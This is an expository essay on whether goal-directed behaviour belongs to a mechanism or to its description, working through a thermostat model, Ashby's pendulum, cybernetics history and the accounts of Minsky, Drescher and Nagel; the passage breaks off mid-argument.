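# Is goal-directed behaviour a property of a mechanism or of its description?

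## What a state-description is, and one thermostat described three ways

Goal-directed behaviour reaches or keeps a certain outcome, or range of outcomes, from many starting points and despite disturbances. That outcome or range is the goal state. A homing pigeon, for example, flies home from wherever its owner releases it. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), writes that the snake plants and thermostats in a house are arguably goal-directed systems too. Philosophers of science have long disputed what makes behaviour goal-directed, as have researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

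One device can have two correct descriptions, only one of which includes a goal. Someone who logs the air temperature of a heated room finds that it settles between 19 and 21 °C whether the room began cold or hot, and returns to that range after a draught. The range looks like a goal state. A physicist could in principle track every particle of the air, the walls and the heater, along with the forces between them, and predict every reading in the log without using the range. Since both descriptions are correct, it is unclear whether the goal belongs to the thermostat or to the way someone chose to describe it.

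### States and variables

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) defines a state as "any well-defined condition or property that can be recognised if it occurs again". The state of a whole is often a list of the states of its parts. For instance, a radio report on a marathon gives the position of each runner at a certain hour. A state-description is a list of this kind, giving the variables and values that specify a system's condition at one moment.

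Only some lists of variables are good enough to predict with. Ashby's example is a pendulum 40 cm long. An experimenter draws it 30° to one side, lets it go and records the angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30°, 10° and −24° (the minus sign marks the far side), so it seems that 10° leads to −24°. To check, the experimenter releases the pendulum from 10°. A quarter of a second later it is at +3° rather than −24°.

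The difference lies in the speed. In the first run the pendulum was already moving fast when it passed 10°, and in the second it started from rest. For small swings, a pendulum of this length obeys

next angle = 0.327 × (angle) + 0.191 × (angular velocity),

with angles in degrees, velocity in degrees per second and a quarter-second between readings. From rest at 10° the formula gives 3.3°. In the first run the angle was, more exactly, 9.8° and the velocity −140.4° per second, which gives 3.2 − 26.8 = −23.6°. So Ashby's rounded figures are right, and the second term of the formula is what a record of angles alone misses.

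Ashby's remedy is to redefine the system by trying other lists of variables. If we add the pendulum's angular velocity to its angle, the present state fixes the next one, and the pendulum is *state-determined* under that description. Adding the mass of the bob instead does not help. The angle alone gives an *underspecified description*, one that omits variables or distinctions on which the system's next state depends.

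Both terms apply to a thing only under a description. Any material object has infinitely many variables. The pendulum has a temperature, an electric conductivity, some chemical impurities, a film of moisture and a population of bacteria, and nobody tries to record them all. Ashby therefore defines a "system" as a list of variables, and says that the definition of a determinate machine refers to "a way of behaving, not to a material thing". In a 1960 passage reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *State-Determined System*, he adds that whoever finds a state-determined set of variables has complete knowledge of the system abstracted in this way, though certainly not of the real machine. He compares this person to a tipster who names the winner of every race but may know nothing else.

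People can choose which list of variables to try, but not whether it works. Rats on controlled diets behaved unpredictably until Gowland Hopkins discovered the importance of vitamins, and no list that left out vitamins would have made them predictable. Still, Ashby leaves a good deal to the observer. He says scientists refuse to study the one-variable pendulum and dismiss it as chaotic, so "it is we who decide" what to accept as machine-like. Elsewhere in the book, two observers, one of whom can see less of a machine than the other, give different accounts of what it does.

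### Coarser descriptions, and mechanisms

*Coarse-graining* means treating several detailed states as one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI systems, gives the usual example from physics, which is to group together all arrangements of gas molecules with the same temperature and pressure. This describes the same gas at a lower resolution. Dropping a variable is a special case of coarse-graining. If we record only the pendulum's angle, we treat all states with that angle as one, however fast the pendulum is moving.

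Coarse-graining always loses detail, but a coarse description can still be enough to predict the next coarse state. Suppose a device steps round a ring of four states, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. If we group 1 with 3 as "odd" and 2 with 4 as "even", then "odd" always leads to "even" and "even" to "odd". This is a *closed coarse description*, meaning that the present coarse state alone fixes the next one. If we group 1 with 2 as "low" and 3 with 4 as "high", then "low" leads to "low" when the device is in state 1 and to "high" when it is in state 2. This second description is underspecified, even though it has the same number of coarse states and describes the same device.

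In *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, the philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield (2012) calls closure of this kind "meshing" between the detailed and the coarse dynamics. When meshing fails, a deterministic device looks indeterministic. Butterfield thinks this need not be mysterious, because we can often identify exactly which missing detail is responsible. In real physics, meshing usually has limits. The equations for diffusion and fluid flow are closed coarse descriptions of molecules, but they may match the detailed dynamics only for a limited time and may fail for a small class of molecular states.

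A *mechanism* is the physical parts of a system and the way they act on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports a minimal definition that philosophers have broadly adopted: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon. A mechanism need not serve a goal, so finding one does not establish that a goal exists. Its boundary also depends on the phenomenon being explained. When the phenomenon is a heater's regulation of a room, the heater's switch belongs to the mechanism and the colour of its casing does not. Someone studying how the casing fades in sunlight would draw the boundary elsewhere.

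### The thermostat

Take a room whose temperature *T*, in °C, changes at the rate

d*T*/d*t* = −0.5(*T* − *T*_out) + 12*u* per hour.

Here *T*_out is the temperature outside, and *u* is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The first term is the heat loss, which cools the room by half a degree an hour for every degree it is warmer than the outside. The second term is the heater, which on its own would add 12 degrees an hour. The thermostat switches the heater on when *T* falls to 19 °C, leaves it on until *T* reaches 21 °C, and then keeps it off until *T* falls to 19 °C again.

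When it is 5 °C outside, a room at 20 °C warms at 4.5 degrees an hour if the heater is on and cools at 7.5 degrees an hour if it is off. The climb from 19 to 21 °C takes about 27 minutes and the fall back about 16. Models of this form are standard in control engineering. Johansson's *Hybrid Control Systems* uses one with thresholds at 18 and 20 °C. Engineers call the gap between the thresholds hysteresis. Without it, the online textbook at modelica.university explains, a heater would turn on and off constantly in response to tiny temperature changes.

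**(i)** The first state-description has one variable, the room temperature *T*. When it is 5 °C outside, a room that starts at 10 °C takes 77 minutes to reach the band between 19 and 21 °C, one that starts at 15 °C takes 40 minutes, and one that starts at 28 °C takes 44 minutes. All three then stay in the band. If an open window lets the temperature drop to 16 °C, the room returns to the band about half an hour after someone shuts the window. This is clearly goal-directed behaviour by the definition given at the outset, and the band is the goal state.

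The same description fails the test that Ashby set for the pendulum. A room at 20 °C may be at 20.4 °C or 19.3 °C six minutes later, depending on the heater, which the description does not include.

**(ii) By room temperature, heater setting and outside temperature.** Adding *u* does for the thermostat what adding velocity did for the pendulum. So long as the outside temperature holds steady, the present values of *T*, *u* and *T*_out fix the values six minutes later, or at any later time. (If the weather changes, the description needs a rule for that as well.)

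When the state includes the heater's setting, the band becomes a region in the space of possible states, containing all temperatures from 19 to 21 °C with the heater either on or off. In any weather the heater can cope with, a system that starts outside this region enters it and then stays there. Johansson draws the corresponding conclusion for the other thermostat, whose temperature ends up swinging between the thresholds whatever the starting temperature and heater setting. So the band in description (i) did not result from leaving out the heater.

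The list of variables doesn't determine what happens next unless the rule for switching is also exact. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) models a thermostat whose state is again a heater mode and a temperature, but the heater *may* come on at any point below 19 °C and *must* be on by 18 °C. At 18.5 °C with the heater off, the model allows the heater either to come on or to stay off. The temperature stays between fixed limits in both cases, so an underspecified description can be definite about the outcome while leaving open how it is reached.

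**(iii) By particles and forces.** The state-description now gives the position and velocity of every particle in the room, the heater, the thermostat and the air outside. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as it warms and breaks an electrical contact. In this description, the strip is a great many metal atoms exerting forces on one another. The same laws govern those atoms whether the room is at 20 °C or 30 °C, and neither the laws nor the list of positions and velocities includes a term for the temperature band.

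The band is missing from the list, and the dynamics differ too. A room that starts at 10 °C with the heater on reaches 21 °C after 104 minutes, when the heater cuts out. An identical room that starts about an hour later, at 28 °C with the heater off, cools past 21 °C at the same moment. From then on the two rooms agree in *T*, *u* and *T*_out, so no one could tell from description (ii) which of them began cold. At the particle level, someone with a full record of either room and its surroundings could still work out how it began, because the basic laws of physics are reversible and two different particle states never lead to the same one. The definition of goal-directed behaviour requires many starts to converge on one outcome, and this doesn't happen at the particle level. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, the physicist Inés Samengo (2017) concludes that goal-directed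 behaviour is absent from the complete description of the world and can appear only when an observer blurs the picture or looks at only part of it.

An obvious reply to that conclusion is that two rooms that match in every particle cannot differ in temperature. Anyone with the full list could compute the temperature and find it between 19 and 21 °C. That band corresponds to a vast set of particle states, and the room does enter that set. Description (ii) is an approximately closed coarse-graining of description (iii). The parties disagree about whether somebody has to draw the boundary of that set before there is a goal, or whether the boundary already exists and can be discovered.

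### What is in dispute

Nobody in this debate needs to suppose that the thermostat is conscious, and Tugby remarks that scientists who explain things by their functions do not imply that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent. The designer's intentions are a separate matter too. Someone chose 19 and 21 °C, but a device with the same parts that came together by accident would obey the same equation. A thermostat with a jammed switch still has the purpose its maker gave it, but it no longer keeps the room in the band.

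There are four main answers to where the goal is. The first is that it is in the machinery, in the parts that respond to the room's temperature and switch the heater to bring it back into range. The second is that goal-directedness is a property of the system relative to chosen variables, so once *T*, *u* and *T*_out are chosen, it is a fact that the room enters the band and stays there. The third, a version of which Samengo holds, is that goals come from what a description leaves out, since the different starts only seem to merge when nobody tracks where the differences went. The fourth is that goals lie in an observer's way of predicting, particularly in what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which is to treat a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and expect it to act accordingly.

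This last answer comes in stronger and weaker forms. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) draw on attempts to detect goals in AI systems to argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that a high score means only that a formal model fits the system well. By contrast, *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) describes a single agent at a physical level without the intentional stance and at a higher level with it, and holds that the higher-level regularities may be real patterns rather than just a product of ignorance about the physics.

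These views differ on three questions. Can anyone ascribe a goal to anything, even a stone, by choosing suitable variables? Does the way the system works make one description fit better than another, as "odd" and "even" fit the ring of four states better than "low" and "high"? What can an experimenter learn by opening the device or altering it, for example by moving the upper threshold to 23 °C and seeing whether the room's temperature changes to match?

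## The view that the goal is in the machinery

On the first of the four views, a thermostat is goal-directed because it has parts that sense the temperature and switch the heater on and off, and it has those parts no matter who describes it. A stone that rolls to the bottom of a hill has no such parts, so it has no goal.

The view owes much to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow sought to defend the concept of purpose, which most scientists of the time distrusted. The paper grew out of an attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes as a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

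### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow begin by defining behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy for what it does, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as it does for a thrown stone or a soaring bird.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. For a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship, that condition is hitting the ship. A clock has no such final condition, although its maker had a purpose and its hands move in an orderly way. Roulette wheels and guns also fail the test, because a roulette wheel is designed to be random and a gun fires just as well at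 nothing in particular.

Rosenblueth and colleagues then divide purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal guide it while it is under way. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour that is guided in this way, such as the torpedo's continual correction of its course. A snake's strike at a frog doesn't qualify, because it is too fast for the snake's eyes to correct the movement. Some teleological behaviour is also predictive. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba just follows whatever it is reacting to. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

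"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. This seems to contradict its example of a snake striking at a frog, which it classes as purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, thinks the paper uses "feedback" in two senses. The snake needs a signal from the frog to begin its strike but none to steer it.

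### How negative feedback works

A flush toilet is the easiest example, and Cziko, in *The Engineering of Purpose*, recommends lifting the lid to watch. When the water level falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve. Water comes in and lifts the float, which closes the valve. The float and the water level thus affect each other in a loop. The feedback is negative because a low level sets off a change that raises it. In positive feedback, a change sets off more of the same, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker begins to howl.

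Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that the usual scheme of linear cause and effect does not apply to systems like this. That seems too strong for the toilet, where every step is an ordinary cause followed by its effect and only the arrangement of the steps is unusual.

The torpedo's loop runs through its steering. Suppose it is heading 20° to one side of the ship, and once a second it measures this error and turns to correct half of it. The error shrinks from 20° to 10°, then 5°, then 2.5°. Now suppose the steering is too strong and turns the torpedo by two and a half times the error. The first turn is 50°, which leaves it 30° off on the other side. A second later it is 45° off on the first side, then 67.5° off on the other, and it misses the ship.

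Rosenblueth and colleagues knew of such swings in machines, and they saw the same thing in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. These patients look normal at rest. When one of them lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. They proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. According to Nahas, Wiener came to the idea through engineering. He asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot like a badly adjusted machine, and Rosenblueth named one at once.

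The patient's growing swings are good evidence that feedback is in the machinery, because the patient's desire for a drink gives no reason to expect them unless we also know about the feedback loop. They are weaker evidence that the goal is in the machinery too, since a loop could explain the swings whether or not anyone calls its end state a goal.

### A fact or an interpretation

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) is an awkward founding text for this view because it sets aside an object's structure and studies only its inputs and outputs. It defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and admits that this definition is vague. It also says that each step of its classification picks out one interesting feature arbitrarily.

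Yet Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also call the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", and say the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". They argue that someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the purpose, and the muscle movements follow. An experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex produces a movement but not a voluntary act, because the current reaches the brain's output pathways without setting off a purpose. This argument assumes that a purpose is something in the body that can be set off.

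Nahas reads the paper as assigning purpose to the study of a system's behaviour, and causes to the study of its inner organisation. If he is right, the three authors did not hold the machinery view. But a defender of the view can adopt what they say about feedback without their definition of purpose. An engineer can determine whether sound from the ship alters the torpedo's rudder, and the answer does not depend on how anyone interprets the torpedo.

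### Taylor's objections and the reply

In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* published the philosopher Richard Taylor's critique of the paper, a reply by two of its three authors, and Taylor's rejoinder.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to nearly every definition in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, he argued, then a still object behaves whenever things move around it. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* never defines "correlation", the word on which its notion of a goal depends, and ordinarily the word means only that two things are mutually related. A stone at the foot of a hill is related to the hill, so on this reading almost any resting place could be a goal. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human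 purposes.

He found the appeal to feedback no more convincing. In a device with feedback, he wrote, "the effects of its behavior themselves enter as causal factors on its behavior". If so, causes already explain what the device does, and purpose adds nothing to the explanation. Pendulums and compass needles also return to one position after a disturbance.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper, but they conceded his point about the compass. In 1943 they had allowed purpose only in active behaviour. Now they said it seemed desirable to call the passive needle's motion purposeful, with its resting position as the goal, and they counted a weighted roulette wheel as purposeful too. Tugby reports that they treated purposefulness as a matter of degree, and held that an observer could test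 for a goal by putting the object in different situations to see whether it still reached the goal.

In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener also give an example, quoted by Cziko, of a car that follows a man along a road, clearly to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether the car is controlled by a human driver or by mechanical sense organs and controls. The example works well against the view that only people have purposes. But it relies on what the car does, so it doesn't support the idea that the goal is in a particular part of the car.

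The reply weakened the machinery view. If a compass needle in thick oil is released 20° from north, then with the right oil its error will very nearly halve every second, giving 20°, 10°, 5°, 2.5°. This is the same as the torpedo's record. If returning to a position is enough for purpose, the torpedo's steering gear is irrelevant to whether the torpedo has a purpose.

Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, has a better answer to Taylor. The external magnetic field alone determines where the needle comes to rest, just as the wind determines the direction of a weathervane. In a feedback device, the same signal can lead to different actions, because the action depends on how the signal compares with a value inside the device, which engineers call the reference value. When the room is at 18 °C, a thermostat set to 20 turns the heater on and one set to 15 leaves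 it off. This account goes further than the 1943 paper, in which the signals come from the goal and no internal value is mentioned.

Tugby describes how some later philosophers also looked inside the device, requiring a negative feedback mechanism for goal-directedness in order to exclude pendulums and balls that roll back to the bottom of a bowl. Ernest Nagel excluded them differently, by requiring that certain variables be independent of one another. Tugby himself wonders whether they need to be excluded, since one could say that the ball is goal-directed to a very low degree.

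### Minsky's difference-engine

If the crew launches the torpedo into an empty sea, it circles, listening, and never hits anything. With no ship, there are no signals from the goal, yet it is natural to say that the torpedo is still hunting for one. Tugby calls a related difficulty the problem of goal failure: a thing can surely pursue a goal that it never reaches, so the goal cannot just be the state in which it ends up.

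An internal description of the goal would solve this, because a description can exist without the thing it describes. It would also answer the old objection that teleology makes the future act on the present. Von Glasersfeld gives the example of a prisoner who plots an escape. His freedom is in the future, if it comes at all, but the idea of freedom is already in his head, and that idea makes him dig.

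The computer scientist Marvin Minsky turned this into a specification for a machine. A difference-engine, according to Minsky, in *Difference-Engines*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, must meet three requirements:

- It contains a description of a "desired" situation.
- It has subagents, meaning simpler parts, that differences between the desired situation and the actual one arouse.
- Each subagent acts in a way that tends to reduce the difference that aroused it.

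A greenhouse controller might have 20 °C and 50% humidity as its desired situation. At 17 °C and 50% humidity, it turns on only the heater, but if the humidity is also down to 30%, it turns on the humidifier too. Minsky credits this design to Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who studied such systems in the late 1950s and called them general problem solvers.

The compass needle and the stone on the hill both fail the first requirement. The torpedo, which was supposed to be the model example, is a harder case. If its steering just turns it towards the side where the sound is louder, no part of it describes a ship, or even a direction. One could say that the wiring describes "equally loud on both sides", but that uses the word "description" very loosely.

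Minsky's wording is also more cautious than his list of three requirements. He asks what process in a machine "could give the impression of having a goal", and says that difference-engines appear to have the qualities we expect of one. The requirements are about the inside of the machine, but his wording leaves open whether a machine that meets them has a goal or only appears to.

### Drescher's choice process

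In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher (2009) sets a higher standard, though he applies it to choosing rather than to goals in general. He imagines a virtual world run by a computer program that specifies how the world begins and how to calculate everything that happens next, so nothing could turn out otherwise. An agent in this world has fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that moving right would get it the fruit and moving left would take it over the edge. Its preferences give the fruit a positive value and the fall a negative one, so it moves right.

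Suppose the fruit has a value of 10 and the fall a value of −100. The program calculates the result of "right" and stores 10, then calculates the result of "left" and stores −100. It compares the two numbers and carries out the action with the larger one. The agent goes right on every run because it always works out what would happen on the left as well. Drescher takes choice to be this kind of computation, which selects an action by how desirable things would be if the agent took it.

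The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had a similar idea before there were computers to try it on. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, he says that for an action to have a purpose is for it to be determined by its agreement with what the agent expects.

Drescher argues that an agent can really make a choice even though its program had settled the outcome from the start, just as a computer really does add up a list of numbers. The sum of 3, 5 and 9 was always going to be 17, but the machine still had to do the addition. An agent that correctly works out what each action would lead to will do better than one that acts at random, or one that does nothing because it takes everything to be settled already. Designers who want capable agents therefore have a reason to build ones that choose, and in a large enough virtual world natural selection would favour them.

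Drescher's process doesn't need different starts to merge, which matters for the argument that goals disappear from a full description because starts never merge at the level of particles. A full description of the virtual world, with every memory cell at every step, would include the cell that holds 10, the cell that holds −100 and the step that compares them, so it would still include the choosing. The machinery view therefore has an advantage if it defines goals by a process instead of by where things end up.

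One objection is that no cell in the list is labelled "what would happen on the left". The cells contain only ones and zeros, and somebody has to interpret one group as a prediction and another as a value. The same is true of addition, since no cell is labelled "17" either. Anyone who denies on these grounds that the agent chooses must also deny that computers add. Some people would accept that and say that computation is also relative to a description. Drescher's comparison doesn't refute them, but it does show that detail and determinism threaten choice no more than they threaten addition.

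The process depends on what *would* be the case if the agent acted, but Drescher admits that he has no formal theory of this "would be-if" relation, which leaves a large gap in his account. The philosopher David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl have each proposed one, but Drescher is not sure that either is right for making choices. The agent can calculate its predictions without such a theory, but we still need to explain what makes a prediction about going left correct when the agent never actually goes left.

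### Whether a dial setting is a goal

A thermostat does not choose in Drescher's sense, because it never computes what would happen if it left the heater off. If it has a goal, the dial is the best candidate for the part that holds it. But the dial is a physical object that affects the room's temperature, and so is the window. Something must make the dial a representation of a goal and the window only a cause. The same question arises with a car's cruise control. Cziko writes in *The Things We Do* that the speed the driver sets "somehow becomes the system's goal or purpose", and the machinery view has to explain how this happens.

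One answer is that the dial has a special role among the causes of the room's temperature. In the model room, the heater runs about 63% of the time when it is 5 °C outside. When it is 0 °C outside, the heater runs about 84% of the time and the room stays between 19 and 21 °C. If a timer kept the heater running 63% of the time instead, the room's average temperature would fall from 20 to 15 °C. The thermostat offsets changes in the weather but not changes to the dial, so turning the dial up by 3 degrees moves the room to between 22 and 24 °C.

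The dial setting can also differ from the temperature the room reaches. When it is −10 °C outside, this heater cannot get the room above 14 °C however long it runs, so it never switches off. It keeps running because the dial is still set to 19 to 21 °C. A device can therefore have a goal it fails to reach, because the goal is the condition in which the device would stop correcting.

But a bowl with a ball in it can do much of this. Tilting the bowl makes the ball settle in a new place, a heavier ball settles where a light one did, and glue on the side may stop the ball before it reaches the bottom. The lowest point of the bowl therefore behaves rather like a dial setting, and hardly anyone would say that the bowl represents a goal.

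The bowl has no sensor that could be wrong, whereas the thermostat does. A nearby candle may keep the thermostat's metal strip above 21 °C while hardly warming the room. The heater then stays off, and within three hours a room that began at 20 °C is down to about 8 °C. The thermostat acts on a signal that stands in for the room's temperature, and that signal can be false. The ball has no signal about its position, and gravity simply acts on it where it is. This difference gives the machinery view a principled way to distinguish the two. However, the distinction depends on sensing and comparing, and a sceptic may still say that the thermostat's "comparison" is only a gap between a metal strip and a contact.

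Von Glasersfeld notes that the user always sets the reference value of a thermostat or an automatic pilot, whereas the prisoner makes up his own. He still accepts that there is a purpose *in* the thermostat, even though it came from outside. But Nahas argues that a goal must originate in an agent to whom it belongs, so no account of organisms' purposes can start from artefacts. Where a goal originates matters a good deal for biology, but less for whether the thermostat is goal-directed now, since the goal's origin makes no difference to how the thermostat works.

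The candle also raises a problem, though. While it burns, the room is cold but the strip is warm, so the heater stays off, as it should if the goal concerns the strip. The engineer William Powers, whose work von Glasersfeld discusses, called his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* because he held that a feedback system controls what it senses. By that reasoning, the thermostat's goal was always the temperature of the strip, even though the householder bought it to keep the room warm.

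## The view that goal-directedness is a system property under chosen variables

Suppose the candle keeps the thermostat's strip 3 °C warmer than the air. The strip still swings between 19 and 21 °C, but the room swings between 16 and 18 °C. On the second of the four views, it is a fact that the device keeps the strip between 19 and 21 °C, and also a fact that it doesn't keep the room in that range. Each fact holds under its own choice of variable, and there is no further fact about what the thermostat's goal really is.

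The fullest version of this view comes from the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, who set it out in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and revised it in a 1977 lecture, "Goal-Directed Processes in Biology". Nagel wanted to show that when biologists explain a process by its goal, they are not using a kind of explanation foreign to physics. According to Tugby, he thought that goal-based and mechanistic explanations differ mostly in emphasis, with the first concentrating on where a process ends and the second on the conditions that started it.

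### Nagel's account

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes two rival accounts that Nagel rejected. The first modelled goal-directedness on conscious human intention. Nagel objected that nothing in a tadpole resembles a desire to become a frog. The second, from the biologist Ernst Mayr, counted a process as goal-directed if an internal program, such as one in the genes, controls it. Nagel replied that the knee-jerk reflex would then count as goal-directed. He also argued that people recognise goal-directed processes without seeing any program, so the definition should rest on behaviour. Okasha finds this last argument weak, and he is right, because how we recognise something is a separate question from what makes it what it is.

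Nagel's own account begins by describing the state of a system S. S has parts A, B, C and so on, and variables give the condition of each part. The state of S at a moment is the list of these conditions, which Nagel writes as (A*x* B*y* C*z*). G is the goal state. A *primary variation* is a change in one variable that would take S out of G if the other variables kept their values. S is "directively organised" towards G if the other variables then change so as to keep S in G or return it there. The environment can be included as another variable.

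His standard example is the proportion of water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. Kidneys take water out of the blood and muscles release water into it. Five litres of blood at 90% contain 4.5 litres of water. If a drink adds half a litre, the proportion rises to 5.0 out of 5.5, or 90.9%. It returns to 90% once the extra water removed by the kidneys and the water held back by the muscles add up to half a litre. The blood ends up in the same state whether the kidneys or the muscles account for most of that half litre.

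Patrick Suppes, a philosopher who studied under Nagel, reduces the account to three requirements in his 1980 review of Nagel's *Teleology Revisited*. More formally, they are as follows.

- *Plasticity*: there is a set of different starting states from which S reaches G, or there are different routes by which it does so.
- *Persistence*: there is a range of disturbances, each of which would keep S out of G if nothing else changed, and for each of them S makes a compensating change.
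- *Independence*: if A can take any value in one range and B any value in another, then every pair of values from the two ranges can occur at the same moment.

Parts of Nagel's account come from earlier work. Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) is the source of the independence requirement, and Sommerhoff also defined adaptation by what a system *would* do if circumstances were different. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite developed plasticity in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). Tugby notes that, for Braithwaite, a different starting position could mean a different environment, not just another place in the same one.

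### How much weather the thermostat can take

The thermostat shows what the account delivers. If the heater in the model room stays on all the time, the temperature stops changing when the heat loss equals the heater's 12 degrees an hour:

0.5(*T* − *T*_out) = 12, so *T* = *T*_out + 24.

With the heater on, the room tends to *T*_out + 24 °C, so the heater can keep it from falling below 19 °C as long as the outside temperature is at least −5 °C. The thermostat cannot cool the room, which tends to *T*_out when the heater is off, so the room stays at or below 21 °C only if the outside does. The thermostat system can therefore keep the room between 19 and 21 °C for outside temperatures between −5 and 21 °C.

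Someone has to choose to record *T*, *u* and *T*_out, but once they have, the limits of −5 and 21 °C don't depend on anyone's choice. Two people who disagree philosophically could test the room in a climate chamber and would get the same two numbers.

But the heater does not compensate across that whole range. When it is −4 °C outside, the heater stays on constantly and the room settles at 20 °C, as it would if the switch had jammed on. When it is 20 °C outside, the heater stays off and the room drifts to 20 °C, as it would without a heater. The thermostat keeps switching the heater on and off only between −3 and 19 °C. Nagel's definition requires a compensating change, so it applies most clearly to this narrower range.

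Nagel treated directive organisation as a matter of degree, which depends on how wide a range of primary variations the system can offset. A heater twice as strong would keep the room within the band down to −29 °C outside, and so would the original heater in a room that lost heat half as fast. Better insulation can therefore make the system more goal-directed on Nagel's measure without any change to the thermostat. Because this range depends on the room, the heater and the thermostat together, Nagel's account differs from the view that the goal is in the parts that sense and switch.

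By this measure, the room might seem to be directed more at "10 to 30 °C" than at "19 to 21 °C". Any system that stays between 19 and 21 °C also stays between 10 and 30 °C, and the room stays in the wider band over a wider range of outside temperatures, from −14 to 30 °C. Okasha counts the failure to identify a single goal among the reasons this approach has arguably failed. In this case, though, we can identify the goal from the room's dynamics. A room that starts at 12 °C is already in the wider band, but it warms up until it reaches 19 to 21 °C, the smallest range that contains its final temperatures for all outside temperatures from −5 to 21 °C.

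An experimenter can sometimes separate two outcomes that normally go together. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in a lake each day as the light changes. Wright thought that this kept their oxygen supply steady, and Okasha thinks it more likely helps them avoid predators. In either case, artificial lamps can show whether the plankton still follow the light when doing so no longer brings the benefit. For this reason, Wright took their goal to be steady light.

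### Pendulums and balls in bowls

When it is 20 °C outside, the model room returns to 20 °C without the thermostat, and the temperature gap halves every 83 minutes. A damped pendulum comes to rest at its lowest point from wherever it starts, and returns there after a gust of wind. A ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side. All three systems are plastic and persistent.

Physicists call this behaviour stability. A state of rest is stable in this sense if a system pushed slightly away from it returns. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports Nagel's arguments that goals are not peculiar to biology. One is that the search for such stability results resembles the biologist's interest in persistence. Another is that mechanics can use extremal principles, which state that a system moves in whatever way makes a certain quantity as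 small or as large as possible. Someone could write classical mechanics in teleological language by starting from these principles.

The comparison with stability helps Nagel to show that biology has no special logic of explanation, but it is much less helpful for distinguishing goal-directed systems from others. Nagel conceded, in a passage quoted in Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, that his two signs of goal-directedness occur in "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". He thought the concept would be superfluous if all of these processes had goals. Bedau adds that faulty devices would then have the wrong goals. If a thermostat with a bent strip held the room at 25 to 27 °C in all weathers, as it might, we would have to say that it was achieving its goal.

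Independence is supposed to exclude the pendulum and the ball. When the bob of a 40 cm pendulum is 10° to one side, gravity pulls it back along its arc with an acceleration of 1.7 metres per second per second, and at 20° with 3.4. The displacement determines the restoring force. With a thermostat, by contrast, the heater may be on or off when the room is at 20 °C.

Nagel's condition excludes the pendulum only if the variables are displacement and restoring force. Ashby's state-determined description uses the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, which are independent because any angle can occur with any velocity at a given moment. The pendulum meets Nagel's condition under that description, so the condition needs a further rule about which variables to compare. Bedau criticises this vagueness, but he concedes that a simple pendulum fails if the condition requires only that two independent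 variables govern the system. He need not concede this, because the pendulum meets that requirement under Ashby's description.

### What happens to independence when we add detail

A more serious objection is that the independence of the variables seems to result from an underspecified description. A working thermostat keeps the heater on when the room is at 18 °C and off when it is at 22 °C. Between 19 and 21 °C, the setting depends on which threshold the room reached last. If we add that fact to the state-description, the heater's setting follows from the other entries. The objection is stronger for a simpler thermostat that switches at exactly 20 °C, because temperature alone determines whether the heater is on, just as displacement determines the force on the ball.

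The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had raised a version of this problem in *Teleology* (1976). When a goal-directed system works properly, its corrections match the disturbances, so the two cannot be independent. Requiring independence would therefore exclude the systems that the requirement was meant to identify.

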